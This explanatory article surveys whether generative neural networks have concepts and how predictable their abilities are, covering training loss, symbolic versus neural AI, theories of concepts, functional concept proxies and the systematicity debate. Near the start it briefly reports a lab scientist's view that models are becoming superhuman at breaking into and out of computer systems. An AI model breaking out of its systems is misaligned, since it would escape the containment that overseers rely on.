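# Whether generative neural networks understand without explicit concepts, and what their unplanned abilities imply for prediction

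## How generative networks are trained and what is in dispute

A generative neural network is a computer program that learns from a large body of examples to predict or produce similar data, such as text, code or images. Large language models, which produce text and code, are the best-known kind and the subject of most of the argument. Their builders choose the program's general layout, the training data and the measure of success, and an automatic procedure determines everything else. Nobody writes in a definition of "mother", a rule of grammar or a law of physics. Researchers disagree about whether a system built this way nevertheless has concepts and understands anything. They also disagree about how well anyone can predict its abilities, given that nobody designed them one by one.

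Generative networks can now do far more than the chatbots of 2022. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes models that operate computers, work with people and with one another, and carry out research projects. He also thinks they are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Models have also begun to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

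### Units, weights and tokens

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by another number, called a weight, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2 has a weighted sum of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. A common choice of function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit's output, called its activation, is 0.4. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The state of a layer at any moment is therefore only a list of numbers, called a vector.

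Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a transformer, the dominant architecture, processes them. The program first looks up a vector for each token, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then updates this vector by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by relevance, an operation called attention. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

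A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, and whatever it has learned lies in them and in the pattern of connections. The activations change with every input. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) describes them as carrying the meanings of the particular words and phrases that the network is processing. The network's input and output are words, but its internal representations are all vectors.

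### Pretraining and the training loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the loop. The weights start at random values. The network takes a stretch of real text and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. The program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and works out a single number, the loss, which is high when the true tokens received low probabilities. A method called backpropagation then calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

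new weight = old weight − (step size) × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

The loop then repeats with other text. The corpus often contains trillions of words. The procedure never refers to grammar, arithmetic or the subject of the text.

The training loss has an exact definition. For a text of T tokens, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true next token:

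loss = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the network, starting from "I", assigns these invented probabilities to the three remaining tokens.

| Text so far | True next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
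| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The three values add up to 6.908, and their average, the loss, is 2.303. Most of it comes from "chocolate", since many words can follow "I really like". If a round of corrections raises the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.04 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to about 2.07. A network that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. An untrained network starts with roughly this loss.

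Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the example it is e^2.303, or about 10, which means the network's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The loss itself is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy".

The loss also measures compression. With logarithms to base 2 instead of base e, −log₂ p is the number of bits an ideal code needs to store the true token, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space. Greene tested this on news articles that appeared a year after the release of Qwen3, a family of models with public weights. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard compression program zstd reduced the articles to 2.47 bits per byte, and a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights reduced them to 0.60. That figure excludes the model itself, which is far larger than the one megabyte of news. The result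 is still good evidence that pretraining does more than store its texts, because the network can hardly have stored articles that nobody had yet written. It learned regularities that hold for new text, and the dispute about concepts is largely about what those regularities are.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample conversations and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. For a math problem, the score can simply be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model has no worked solution to imitate, so training reinforces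 whatever steps tend to lead to the right answer.

This signal carries much less information than the one in pretraining, where the model is corrected on every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly estimates the difference. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and a single attempt at a task near the limit of a recent model's ability can run to more than a million tokens. The model then gets less than one bit of feedback per million tokens it generates.

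Even so, reinforcement learning has had a large effect on ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In his figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The later model, o1, is a reasoning model, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Part of its advantage comes from this extra work at the time of use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the organisation's own index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, a change that roughly coincides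 with the rise of reasoning models. The timing is weak evidence of a cause, but thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also interprets OpenAI's own data as showing that its pretraining barely improved between 2023 and late 2025 and that nearly all the progress came from later stages.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out ones that pretraining has already produced. Raschka holds that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives access to it. Pachocki similarly writes of "unlocking" a capability of pretrained models. Kaplan, by contrast, describes the later stage as teaching models to solve science problems and write code. The difference matters for forecasting because a sufficiently good study of the base model could find the abilities early if they are already latent there, but not if reward builds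 them.

### The same task with written rules and with learned weights

Earlier research in artificial intelligence mostly took the opposite approach, called symbolic AI, in which people wrote the concepts down. A symbol here is a discrete item that stands for something and that a program handles by rules that depend only on its form. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that such a system stores facts and rules for operating on them, and infers new facts by applying the rules.

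Family relationships make a convenient example, because researchers have tackled them in both ways. A symbolic program might hold two facts and a rule:

- Christopher has wife Penelope.
- Victoria has father Christopher.
- If X has father Y, and Y has wife Z, then X has mother Z.

When asked for Victoria's mother, the program matches X to Victoria, Y to Christopher and Z to Penelope, and returns Penelope. The concept of a mother is explicit in that a reader can point to the line that defines it. The reader can also see, without running the program, that the line is faulty, because if Christopher had remarried, the program would report Victoria's stepmother as her mother.

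In *Learning distributed representations of concepts*, Hinton (1986) gave a small network the same kind of task. He drew up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and twelve relationships such as father, niece and husband. The input was a person and a relationship, the desired output was the right relative, and backpropagation adjusted the weights. According to *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), the network needed around 15,000 passes through the examples, and then also correctly answered questions about facts he had kept out of training. In those questions, the person asked about had never appeared in training together with the person who was the right answer, so a learner that only recorded which names go together would have failed.

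According to cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, Hinton found that the network's internal representations had come to distinguish nationality, generation and branch of the family. The input contained none of these features, but keeping track of them lowered the error.

In work of this kind, called subsymbolic, the system operates numerically on many units, none of which need stand for anything alone. Networks trained this way tend to spread each piece of information over many units and to use each unit for several pieces at once. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) counts this among the main lessons of 1980s research. Today's language models descend from those networks. *Looking forward* (2025), a study of linguistic theory, observes that these models write fluent language without relying overtly on any of the symbolic structures linguists use to describe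 it.

Hinton said in an interview with Yascha Mounk that the symbolic approach declined because it modelled slow, deliberate reasoning and neglected intuition. Some researchers still pursue it. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a purely symbolic program for ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The program solved 13.33% of the public tasks for $0.000035 each, and a person can read every step of its reasoning. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to symbols alone, and they got their best result, 31.53%, by combining the program with a neural network.

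### Understanding, forecasting and how they are connected

Hinton holds that language models understand. He told R&D World that people understand language "in much the same way" as these models do, and that the rival account, based on symbolic rules, never worked. Sceptics attribute the models' performance to memory and shallow pattern matching, and they point to cases in which trivially rewording a task makes performance collapse.

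A network's training objective alone does not show whether the network can reason or understand. Sceptics often argue that a network trained to predict the next token does nothing but predict tokens, and so cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument overlooks later training, which has other objectives, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of the system. Hinton's small network was trained only to name the right relative, yet it learned to track generations. Rejecting the argument does not show that any network understands. Answering that question requires studying the behaviour and inner workings of trained networks.

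The family example also shows why that study may leave people divided. The network's sensitivity to generations looks like a concept because it captures something general and the network uses it to answer correctly. But it works only for 24 particular people. Hinton's design has no input for a 25th, whereas the symbolic rule applies to a new family once someone enters the facts. Whether the network has the concept of a generation depends on how general a concept must be.

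The dispute about forecasting also starts from how these systems are made. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of one simple step repeated an enormous number of times. He writes that his company's large training runs are experiments, and that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) adds that the many techniques around a modern model mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor, rather than designing one from scratch. He also concedes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalization, which would explain how a network will behave in situations unlike those in its training. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear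 at which level of loss.

Explicit concepts would help with both problems. From the three lines about Victoria's family, a reader can see why the program answers "Penelope" and predict that it will handle any new family but have trouble with stepmothers. The only way to know whether Hinton's network would answer the held-back questions was to ask them. If trained networks contain something close to concepts, in a form that people can find and read, people might regain some of the symbolic program's advantages by explaining why a model gives its answers and predicting on better grounds where it will fail.

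The connection is not strict, however. Some forecasts require no knowledge of a model's concepts or inner workings. Kaplan notes, for example, that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Explanations can also come too late to be forecasts. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers can often trace an ability back to the training data once the model exists, and they give the example of a language model that produces plausible chess moves. Thousands of game transcripts in its data would largely explain this ability, but someone has to notice the ability before they know to look for the transcripts.

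## What it means to have a concept, and to have it explicitly

### Four senses of "explicit"

The symbolic program for Victoria's family has an explicit concept of a mother in more than one sense. A programmer wrote the definition, the program stores it as a discrete symbol in a rule, and that rule produces the answers. These properties usually went together in symbolic AI, but they can come apart. The ability to put a concept into words is a further property, which the family program lacks. A concept can therefore be explicit in four senses:

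- the designers wrote it in;
- the system stores it as a discrete symbol;
- it is an internal state that researchers can locate and that the system uses to produce its output;
- the system can report it in words.

An early symbolic program by Patrick Winston had an explicit concept of an arch without quite having the concept itself. Boge (2024) recounts in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that the program received examples and counterexamples of arches made of blocks and built a formal description of an arch. Nobody had written that description, but Winston had supplied its vocabulary, such as the relations "left of" and "supported by".

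Neural networks can lack a concept in both of those senses and still have it in the third. Iten and colleagues, in a study that Boge discusses, trained a network to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions. All the information had to pass through three units in the middle of the network. The equation for a damped pendulum contains two constants, one for the damping and one for the force that pulls the pendulum back. After training, one unit was almost inactive and the other two each tracked one of these constants, although nobody had given the network either concept.

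A unit can track a quantity without affecting the output, so researchers also need to change the unit's activity and see what happens. In a network that generates images, Bau and colleagues found units whose activity matched the presence of trees and set those units to zero. The more units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. The network had an internal state that researchers could find and that helped to produce trees, although nobody had defined a tree for it and it stored no discrete symbol for one.

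The claim that generative networks work "without explicit concepts" is therefore ambiguous. It is true of how people build these networks and mostly true of how the networks store information, but false if it means that nothing inside them corresponds to a tree. A network's verbal output is a poor guide to whether it uses a concept internally. A language model can define a tree even if that definition plays no part in how it handles trees elsewhere, and the image generator used its tree units even though it could not produce words.

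Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, points out a further ambiguity in the third sense. If researchers need special tools to find a rule of grammar inside a network, the rule is not explicit to them, because they cannot simply read it off. It is still explicit in that someone could in principle describe what the network encodes. Some structures might guide a network's behaviour but resist any such description, and those would be much more deeply hidden.

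### What theories of concepts require

A state that researchers can locate and that affects the output is not necessarily a concept. A thermostat's sensor tracks temperature and switches on the heating, but few people would say the thermostat has a concept of warmth. The further requirements depend partly on what kind of thing a concept is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) distinguishes three main views. Most cognitive scientists treat concepts as mental representations that make up thoughts. Other philosophers treat them as abilities, so that having the concept of a cat might consist in telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about them. On a third view, which derives from Gottlob Frege, concepts are abstract meanings that different thinkers can share. The choice of view affects what counts as evidence that a network has a concept. If concepts are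 abilities, good enough behaviour is sufficient evidence. If they are representations, researchers also have to examine the network's internal states. If they are abstract meanings, the network must be able to "grasp" them, but critics object that nobody has explained what grasping is, even for people.

Those who treat concepts as representations also disagree about their structure, and each theory stresses a different test.

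| Theory | What makes a representation the concept of a dog | What the theory stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Classical theory | It consists of a definition that fits all dogs and nothing else | Applying the right conditions |
| Prototype theory | It lists typical properties, and dogs have enough of them | Recognising dogs in their varied appearances |
| Theory theory | It has a certain role in a body of beliefs about animals | Links to other concepts, and revision as beliefs change |
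| Atomism | It stands in the right causal relation to dogs | A connection to the world |

The classical theory sets a standard that people rarely meet. Philosophers have produced very few undisputed definitions, so a network's lack of definitions is a weak reason for denying it concepts. The prototype theory is much easier for a network to satisfy, because networks are good at learning which properties tend to occur together. But the prototype theory has trouble explaining considered judgments. If surgeons made a dog look like a raccoon, most people, including children, would say it was still a dog. The theory theory explains this judgment by people's beliefs about what lies beneath an animal's appearance.

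Pluralists accept that concepts have several kinds of structure, each of which explains something different. Eliminativists conclude from the same variety that psychology should drop the term "concept". Researchers also disagree about the format of concepts. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue that vectors can support the similarities, categories, definitions and relations that human concepts support. If they are right, the lack of discrete symbols does not by itself rule out concepts.

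### A dog, a parrot and a protein predictor

Many philosophers hold that having concepts requires being able to recombine them. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) imagines a dog that treats another dog, M, sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog, N, as a threat. A plausible explanation is that the dog represents the individuals and the roles separately and can combine them in different ways. Gareth Evans's generality constraint is stricter. Anyone who can think that N is a threat, and who has the concept of a partner, must also be able to think that N is a partner, and the same applies to every individual and property the thinker has a concept of. The imagined dog has shown only three of the four possible combinations, because it has never treated N as a partner.

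Camp thinks recombination alone is too weak a condition for having concepts, and adds that thought must also be independent of the present stimulus. Many animals meet this condition, since they can travel by a new route to a place they cannot currently perceive. Shea (2022) similarly stresses thinking that is not prompted by the surroundings, such as working out what to do next. Quilty-Dunn rejects the condition and agrees with Jerry Fodor that concepts are representations of a certain sort and require no particular abilities.

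The condition is also hard to apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as the stimulus. A model that processes only text never encounters a dog, so all its representations of dogs are independent of actual dogs, but none are independent of its input, because it does nothing until it receives text. The useful test is whether the model can bring in information that the prompt neither contains nor directly calls for.

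Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts*, developed a more detailed standard with animals in mind. On their account, a creature has the concept of red only if it meets four conditions:

- it represents red in a stable way across a range of objects;
- it also represents other properties of the same objects, such as their shape;
- it can pick out the colour even when nothing in the stimulus makes the colour stand out;
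- it places red among the colours, rather than, say, among warning signals.

These conditions amount to a minimal net of contrasting concepts. To have the concept of red, a creature also needs concepts of at least one other colour and of two contrasting properties of another type, such as round and square, that can combine with the colours but not with each other. Newen and Bartels also hold that there must be a difference between correct and incorrect use, which a creature shows by detecting some of its own mistakes.

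Their main example is Alex, a parrot that Irene Pepperberg studied. She showed him pairs of objects and asked what was the same or different about them. He had to answer for new objects and for colours not yet used in the test. Alex was right about 85% of the time on tasks that required separating colour, shape and material. A fixed link between red things and the sound "red" could not explain this, because the right answer depended on the question as well as on the objects.

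The philosopher Robert Brandom has a stricter standard for having a concept, which is grasping how it bears on other concepts in inference. He compares parrots to thermostats because he thinks they do not meet this standard. *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* (2020) uses Pepperberg's work to argue against him. Her tests count against the comparison, since a thermostat cannot treat two objects as the same in colour but different in shape. However, they do not show that Alex could draw the wide range of inferences that a person draws from "this is red".

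Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Boge reports that its second version outperformed about 100 rival methods in a 2020 competition and matched experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases. Its designers supplied some knowledge of physics, geometry and evolutionary history, but training determined how the program used it. AlphaFold must track something general, because it succeeds on proteins outside its training data. But it only turns sequences into shapes and cannot use what it has learned about folding to answer a different kind of question, so its behaviour gives no evidence of free recombination or of a net of contrasts. Alex's abilities were far more modest, but they are better evidence of concepts because he was tested in more varied ways.

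### Functional concept proxies

Boge proposes a category for systems that do much of what concepts make possible without clearly having any. He starts from a modest notion of concepts as fairly stable, revisable representations that have some meaning and explain successful behaviour. A functional concept proxy, for a given set of tasks T, is an internal structure that has all the effects a concept would have in every task in T, but not in at least one task outside T. Similarly, a proxy at a company meeting can vote in a colleague's place but does not take over the rest of his job.

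By this definition, even an automatic door may have a proxy for a person. Boge thinks deep networks are unusual because they develop proxies themselves. He cites the pendulum and tree experiments and a particle physics study by Chang and colleagues, who used a network to recognise collisions that involved a hypothetical particle. Its inputs were basic measurements and did not include the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from such measurements. The researchers then reweighted the data so that every value of the mass was equally common, which removed the information about it. In the simpler of two cases, the network then did no better than guessing, so it had evidently relied on the mass.

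Boge nevertheless denies that the network had the concept of mass. It had no representation of particles that scatter and decay, so it would fail at any task that required those connections. He also holds that concepts gain new links as a thinker learns. A student who has barely heard of epigenetics can gradually connect the term with diabetes, antibiotics and much else. He doubts that a network can acquire this flexibility by minimising a single measure of error.

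Boge's most concrete evidence comes from the image generator. Some of its pictures contained greyish-violet smudges, which Bau and colleagues traced to particular units and removed by switching those units off. A person would never learn that such smudges belong in a bedroom. If the network treats smudges just as it treats beds, Boge argues, then it has probably learned correlations between patterns of pixels and has no concept of a bed. However, switching off the faulty units improved the pictures, which suggests that they were separate from whatever produced the beds. The network could therefore have a concept of a bed despite the defect.

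Adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to mislead a network, strengthen his case. In a famous example, an image classifier correctly recognised a panda, but when faint noise was added to the picture, it classified the animal as a gibbon with even greater confidence. Simulated snow and fog can also cause serious errors, and heavier snow does not reliably cause more of them, although it hides more of the object. How much a change affects the network's classification clearly does not match how large the change looks to a person.

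Boge finds it contrived to reply that the network has concepts, but alien ones. He argues that if a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man because of a little make-up, nobody would credit the officer with alien concepts. Other researchers have found that people can often predict which wrong label a network will give to an adversarial image. They also argue that comparing networks with people is unfair, because the network must choose from a fixed list of labels. Boge answers that these results cover only a selected part of the images that mislead networks.

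Boge sees little evidence that current systems are conscious, which is another reason for caution because some philosophers hold that nothing can have mental representations without consciousness. He puts more weight on the missing links, however, and does not claim to have settled the question. He allows that it will become easier to attribute concepts to networks once they combine several kinds of input.

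That concession supports the main objection to his view, that proxies and concepts may differ only in degree. His definition depends on a set of tasks that can grow. Each time a network gains a new link, the proxy works in more situations, and no particular link turns it into a concept. Human concepts have limits as well, since most people can use the concept of a fruit in a shop but would fail a botanist's test.

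The best defence of a sharper line is that networks fail in different ways from people, not just more often. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues that current models succeed and fail on tests developed for animals, children and patients with brain damage in a pattern unlike that of any natural intelligence. But a system that had some concepts and lacked others could also produce an odd pattern. Boge's main examples are small networks with narrow tasks, and his argument from a single measure of error applies less well to language models. Their single objective is to predict text, but the text covers every subject, so a network is rewarded for connecting epigenetics with diabetes wherever writers do. His view is most convincing as a warning that success on one set of tasks does not guarantee the flexibility that usually comes with a concept.

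### The "Actually Smart Hans" problem

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to slight cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on features that do not hold beyond the training and test data. Boge is more concerned with the opposite case, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans" problem. A network predicts very well by tracking a feature that holds throughout a large body of data, but humans have no concept for that feature. Scientists would then be unable to explain the correct predictions or build a theory from them.

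The pendulum experiment shows how this could happen. The researchers could interpret the three units because they already knew the two constants and could compare each unit's activity with them. If a network had learned an equally useful quantity unknown to physics, they would have seen only numbers that went up and down. Physicists arrived at concepts such as spin and entanglement through a long exchange between theory and evidence, and Boge doubts that anyone could simply read such concepts off a network. AlphaFold already comes close to this problem. A staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding project, observed that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

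Boge thinks the problem is worse if networks have only proxies for concepts, though it arises either way. A system with concepts could teach them to people, whereas the explanations of a system with only proxies might seem like nonsense. This worry applies more to a program that outputs a protein's shape than to one that outputs a mathematical proof, whose steps people can check. Science has recovered from a similar position before. Johannes Rydberg's formula described the spacing of spectral lines without explaining it, and Niels Bohr later said that it had strongly influenced his model of the atom. But Rydberg's formula was a single line with one adjustable constant, which gave theorists far more to start from than a network's weights do.

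### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies described tacit knowledge as a state between following a rule by accident and storing it explicitly. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, its behaviour may fit both the rule that floppy ears mean a dog and the rule that round pupils mean a dog. That fit does not show which rule, if either, explains its answers. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when a structure inside it produces the behaviour the rule describes, even though the system does not store the rule explicitly.

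Budding explains his three requirements with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- The inputs and outputs must have meanings. The network meets this requirement because they are sentences and names of cities.
- The same internal mechanism must handle all the sentences that depend on the same fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris. Davies calls this causal systematicity. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail here.
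- Inputs with the same meaning must share some internal property that sends them to that mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last requirement. In the networks he had in mind, "coffee" produces a somewhat different pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns share no single property. Budding replies that requiring an identical property is too strict. Language models give similar vectors to inputs with similar meanings, and this may be enough for the same mechanism to process them. A transformer starts with a fixed vector for each token, which gives the two coffee phrases something in common, but this does not help with two descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that share no words. Her argument therefore depends on whether similar vectors lead to common processing.

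Her evidence comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. This pointed to certain parts of the middle layers. When they altered weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Such edits usually carried over to rephrased questions and mostly did not affect unrelated facts. If the network had memorised separate sentences, an edit should have changed its answer to only one of them.

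Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and one later result weakens it considerably. Hase and colleagues found that editing other places in the model worked about as well as editing the place where tracing had located the fact. An edit might therefore add a new association that overrides the old one. If so, its spread to rephrased questions would be weak evidence of how the model had stored the original. Tacit knowledge also falls short of concepts by some standards. Critics object that knowing the capital of France requires a concept of France, whereas a tacit state can guide a sentence without being available for any other thought.

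### Concepts as an interface

Shea's account of concepts in *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) centres on wide availability. Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, illustrates it with the concept of lavender. Someone can reason abstractly that because lavender is a purple plant, some plants are purple. When deciding whether to plant it by the front door, the same person can imagine how it would look there and how the bees would sound in the morning. In Shea's view, both kinds of thinking use the same representation. It combines with others like a word in a sentence, and it also "plugs into" the systems for sight, smell, movement and emotion, which then "play" a simulated scene.

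Fisher argues that language models fail this test because they cannot see, smell or pick lavender, and so cannot simulate doing so. She adds that they seem to have no long-term memory for facts about lavender and merely produce likely sequences of words that happen to express such facts. The Eiffel Tower experiments cast doubt on her second point. However those edits are interpreted, a lasting change in the weights altered the model's answers to many differently worded questions, which is at least part of what a memory does. Her first point applies best to models trained only on text, since developers can add images, video and robotic control.

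Shea's reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions, and does not insist that a system without such simulations lacks concepts. A demanding definition would require everything he finds in human thinking, including working memory, control of attention and a mental space in which different kinds of information form a single scene. A less demanding one might require only that representations combine freely for any purpose. Young children, computer systems and perhaps some animals could then have concepts, but concepts alone would not give them the powerful kind of reasoning that people have. These features may also come in degrees.

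Shea is unsure even about simulation, because a text-trained model that has learned which colours resemble which may have an internal colour space in which a simple simulation could run. He suggests the deeper difference may be the human ability to combine separate kinds of representation into one situation. This helps people with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant to a decision without checking everything they know. He leaves open whether engineers will soon give AI systems the same ability or whether it is still far out of reach.

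## The argument that thinking requires symbols

In the 1980s, small networks like Hinton's became popular as models of the human mind, an approach that its supporters called connectionism. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that it could not explain how people think. Both held the older view, which they called classical, that thinking consists of operations on symbols. Their argument has three premises:

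1. Human thought is productive and systematic.
2. The only good explanation is that mental representations consist of reusable parts, and that mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged.
3. A neural network either lacks such representations and processes or has them because it implements a symbol system.

They concluded that networks might describe the machinery that runs the mind's symbol system, but could not replace that system in a theory of thinking. The argument is about people, but if it is right, a generative network must also contain a symbol system to think as people do.

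Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a classical machine must have explicit symbols, but they allowed that the rules operating on those symbols might be built into its wiring and stated nowhere. Of the four senses of "explicit", their argument therefore concerns the one in which a system stores a concept as a discrete symbol.

### Productivity, systematicity and parts

Productivity is the ability to form and understand an unlimited number of thoughts or sentences with limited means. Nobody lives long enough to use infinitely many sentences, so the claim that people are productive is about what their knowledge would allow with more time and memory. Pencil and paper let people do longer sums without teaching them anything new about addition. A classical computer can likewise gain memory without any change to its program. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network cannot, because adding units also adds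 connections, which changes how it computes. Today's transformers partly escape this objection because they can reread the text they have written and so use it as extra memory, up to a maximum length, while their weights stay the same.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, doubted that productivity was essential to human thought. They pointed out that people cannot understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it is grammatical. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily understand other sentences with many nested clauses, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. Still, they preferred not to depend on a claim about unlimited abilities, so they rested their case mainly on systematicity.

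Systematicity is a link between mental abilities, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A traveller who relies on a phrase book lacks this link in the language she is using. She might memorise the words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never know their language in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. If an animal can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, it should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Reasoning is also systematic. Anyone who can infer that John went shopping when told that John and Mary went can also infer it when told that John, Mary and Susan went.

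Shared parts would explain these links. If the thought that John loves Mary consists of representations of John, loving and Mary in a certain arrangement, then anyone who can think it already has everything needed to think that Mary loves John. The parts must also keep the same meaning from one thought to another. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. Systematicity fails for idioms because their words don't keep their usual meanings. Knowing the words "kick" and "bucket" does not help anyone understand "kick the bucket".

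To show why networks seemed unable to provide such parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. This rule works for any P and Q because the conclusion is literally part of the premise. The network has one node for "A and B", another for A, and a connection between them. The first node has no parts. Its label contains the letter A, but the label is there only for people reading the diagram. To also infer C from "C and D", the network needs more nodes and another connection.

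Such a design allows odd gaps. A network could draw the right conclusion from statements about two or four people but not three. Its builders could make sure that every network with a node for "John loves Mary" also has one for "Mary loves John", but Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this would only stipulate systematicity. They argued that a theory of the mind has to name a mechanism that produces it, and the only one they knew of was a symbol system.

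### How systematic people are

Some critics denied that thought is systematic, and others said they did not understand the claim. Brian McLaughlin, who often wrote with Fodor, replied in *Systematicity redux* (2009) by explaining the notion more carefully, and maintained that connectionists still had to meet the challenge.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed exceptions to this premise for idioms, for long arguments that overload memory, and for animals that respond to a special pattern, such as a predator's shape, as an undivided whole. Their argument can hold despite many exceptions, because it requires only that abilities come in related groups far more often than they would if people acquired each one separately, and this is hard to deny of adult speakers. The exceptions matter more for choosing between explanations of systematicity. If it follows automatically from the design of the mind, every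 lapse needs a further explanation, such as limited memory, whereas some lapses are to be expected if people acquire it gradually.

### Structure without symbols as parts

The most detailed reply to the second premise is Smolensky's (1990) *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He showed that a vector can encode the full structure of a sentence even though no part of the vector is a symbol for any word in the sentence.

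Adding up the word vectors gives the same result for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John." Suppose John is the vector (2, 1) and Mary is (1, 3). If we leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the sum is (3, 4) either way. Smolensky therefore also assigns a vector to each role a person can fill. In this example, the lover is (1, 1) and the loved one is (1, −1).

To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies each number in the person's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written ⊗. The network then adds the products for the two person-role pairs to represent the whole sentence.

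| Step | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the lover | John ⊗ lover = (2, 2, 1, 1) | Mary ⊗ lover = (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| Bind the loved one | Mary ⊗ loved = (1, −1, 3, −3) | John ⊗ loved = (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Add the products | (3, 1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The two sentences now have different vectors, and the network can read out who fills each role. To find the lover in the first sentence, it splits the vector into the pairs (3, 1) and (4, −2) and combines each pair with the role vector (1, 1):

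3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4

4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2

The result is (4, 2). Dividing it by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives John's vector, (2, 1). The same steps with the other role vector, (1, −1), give (2, 6) and then Mary's vector, (1, 3).

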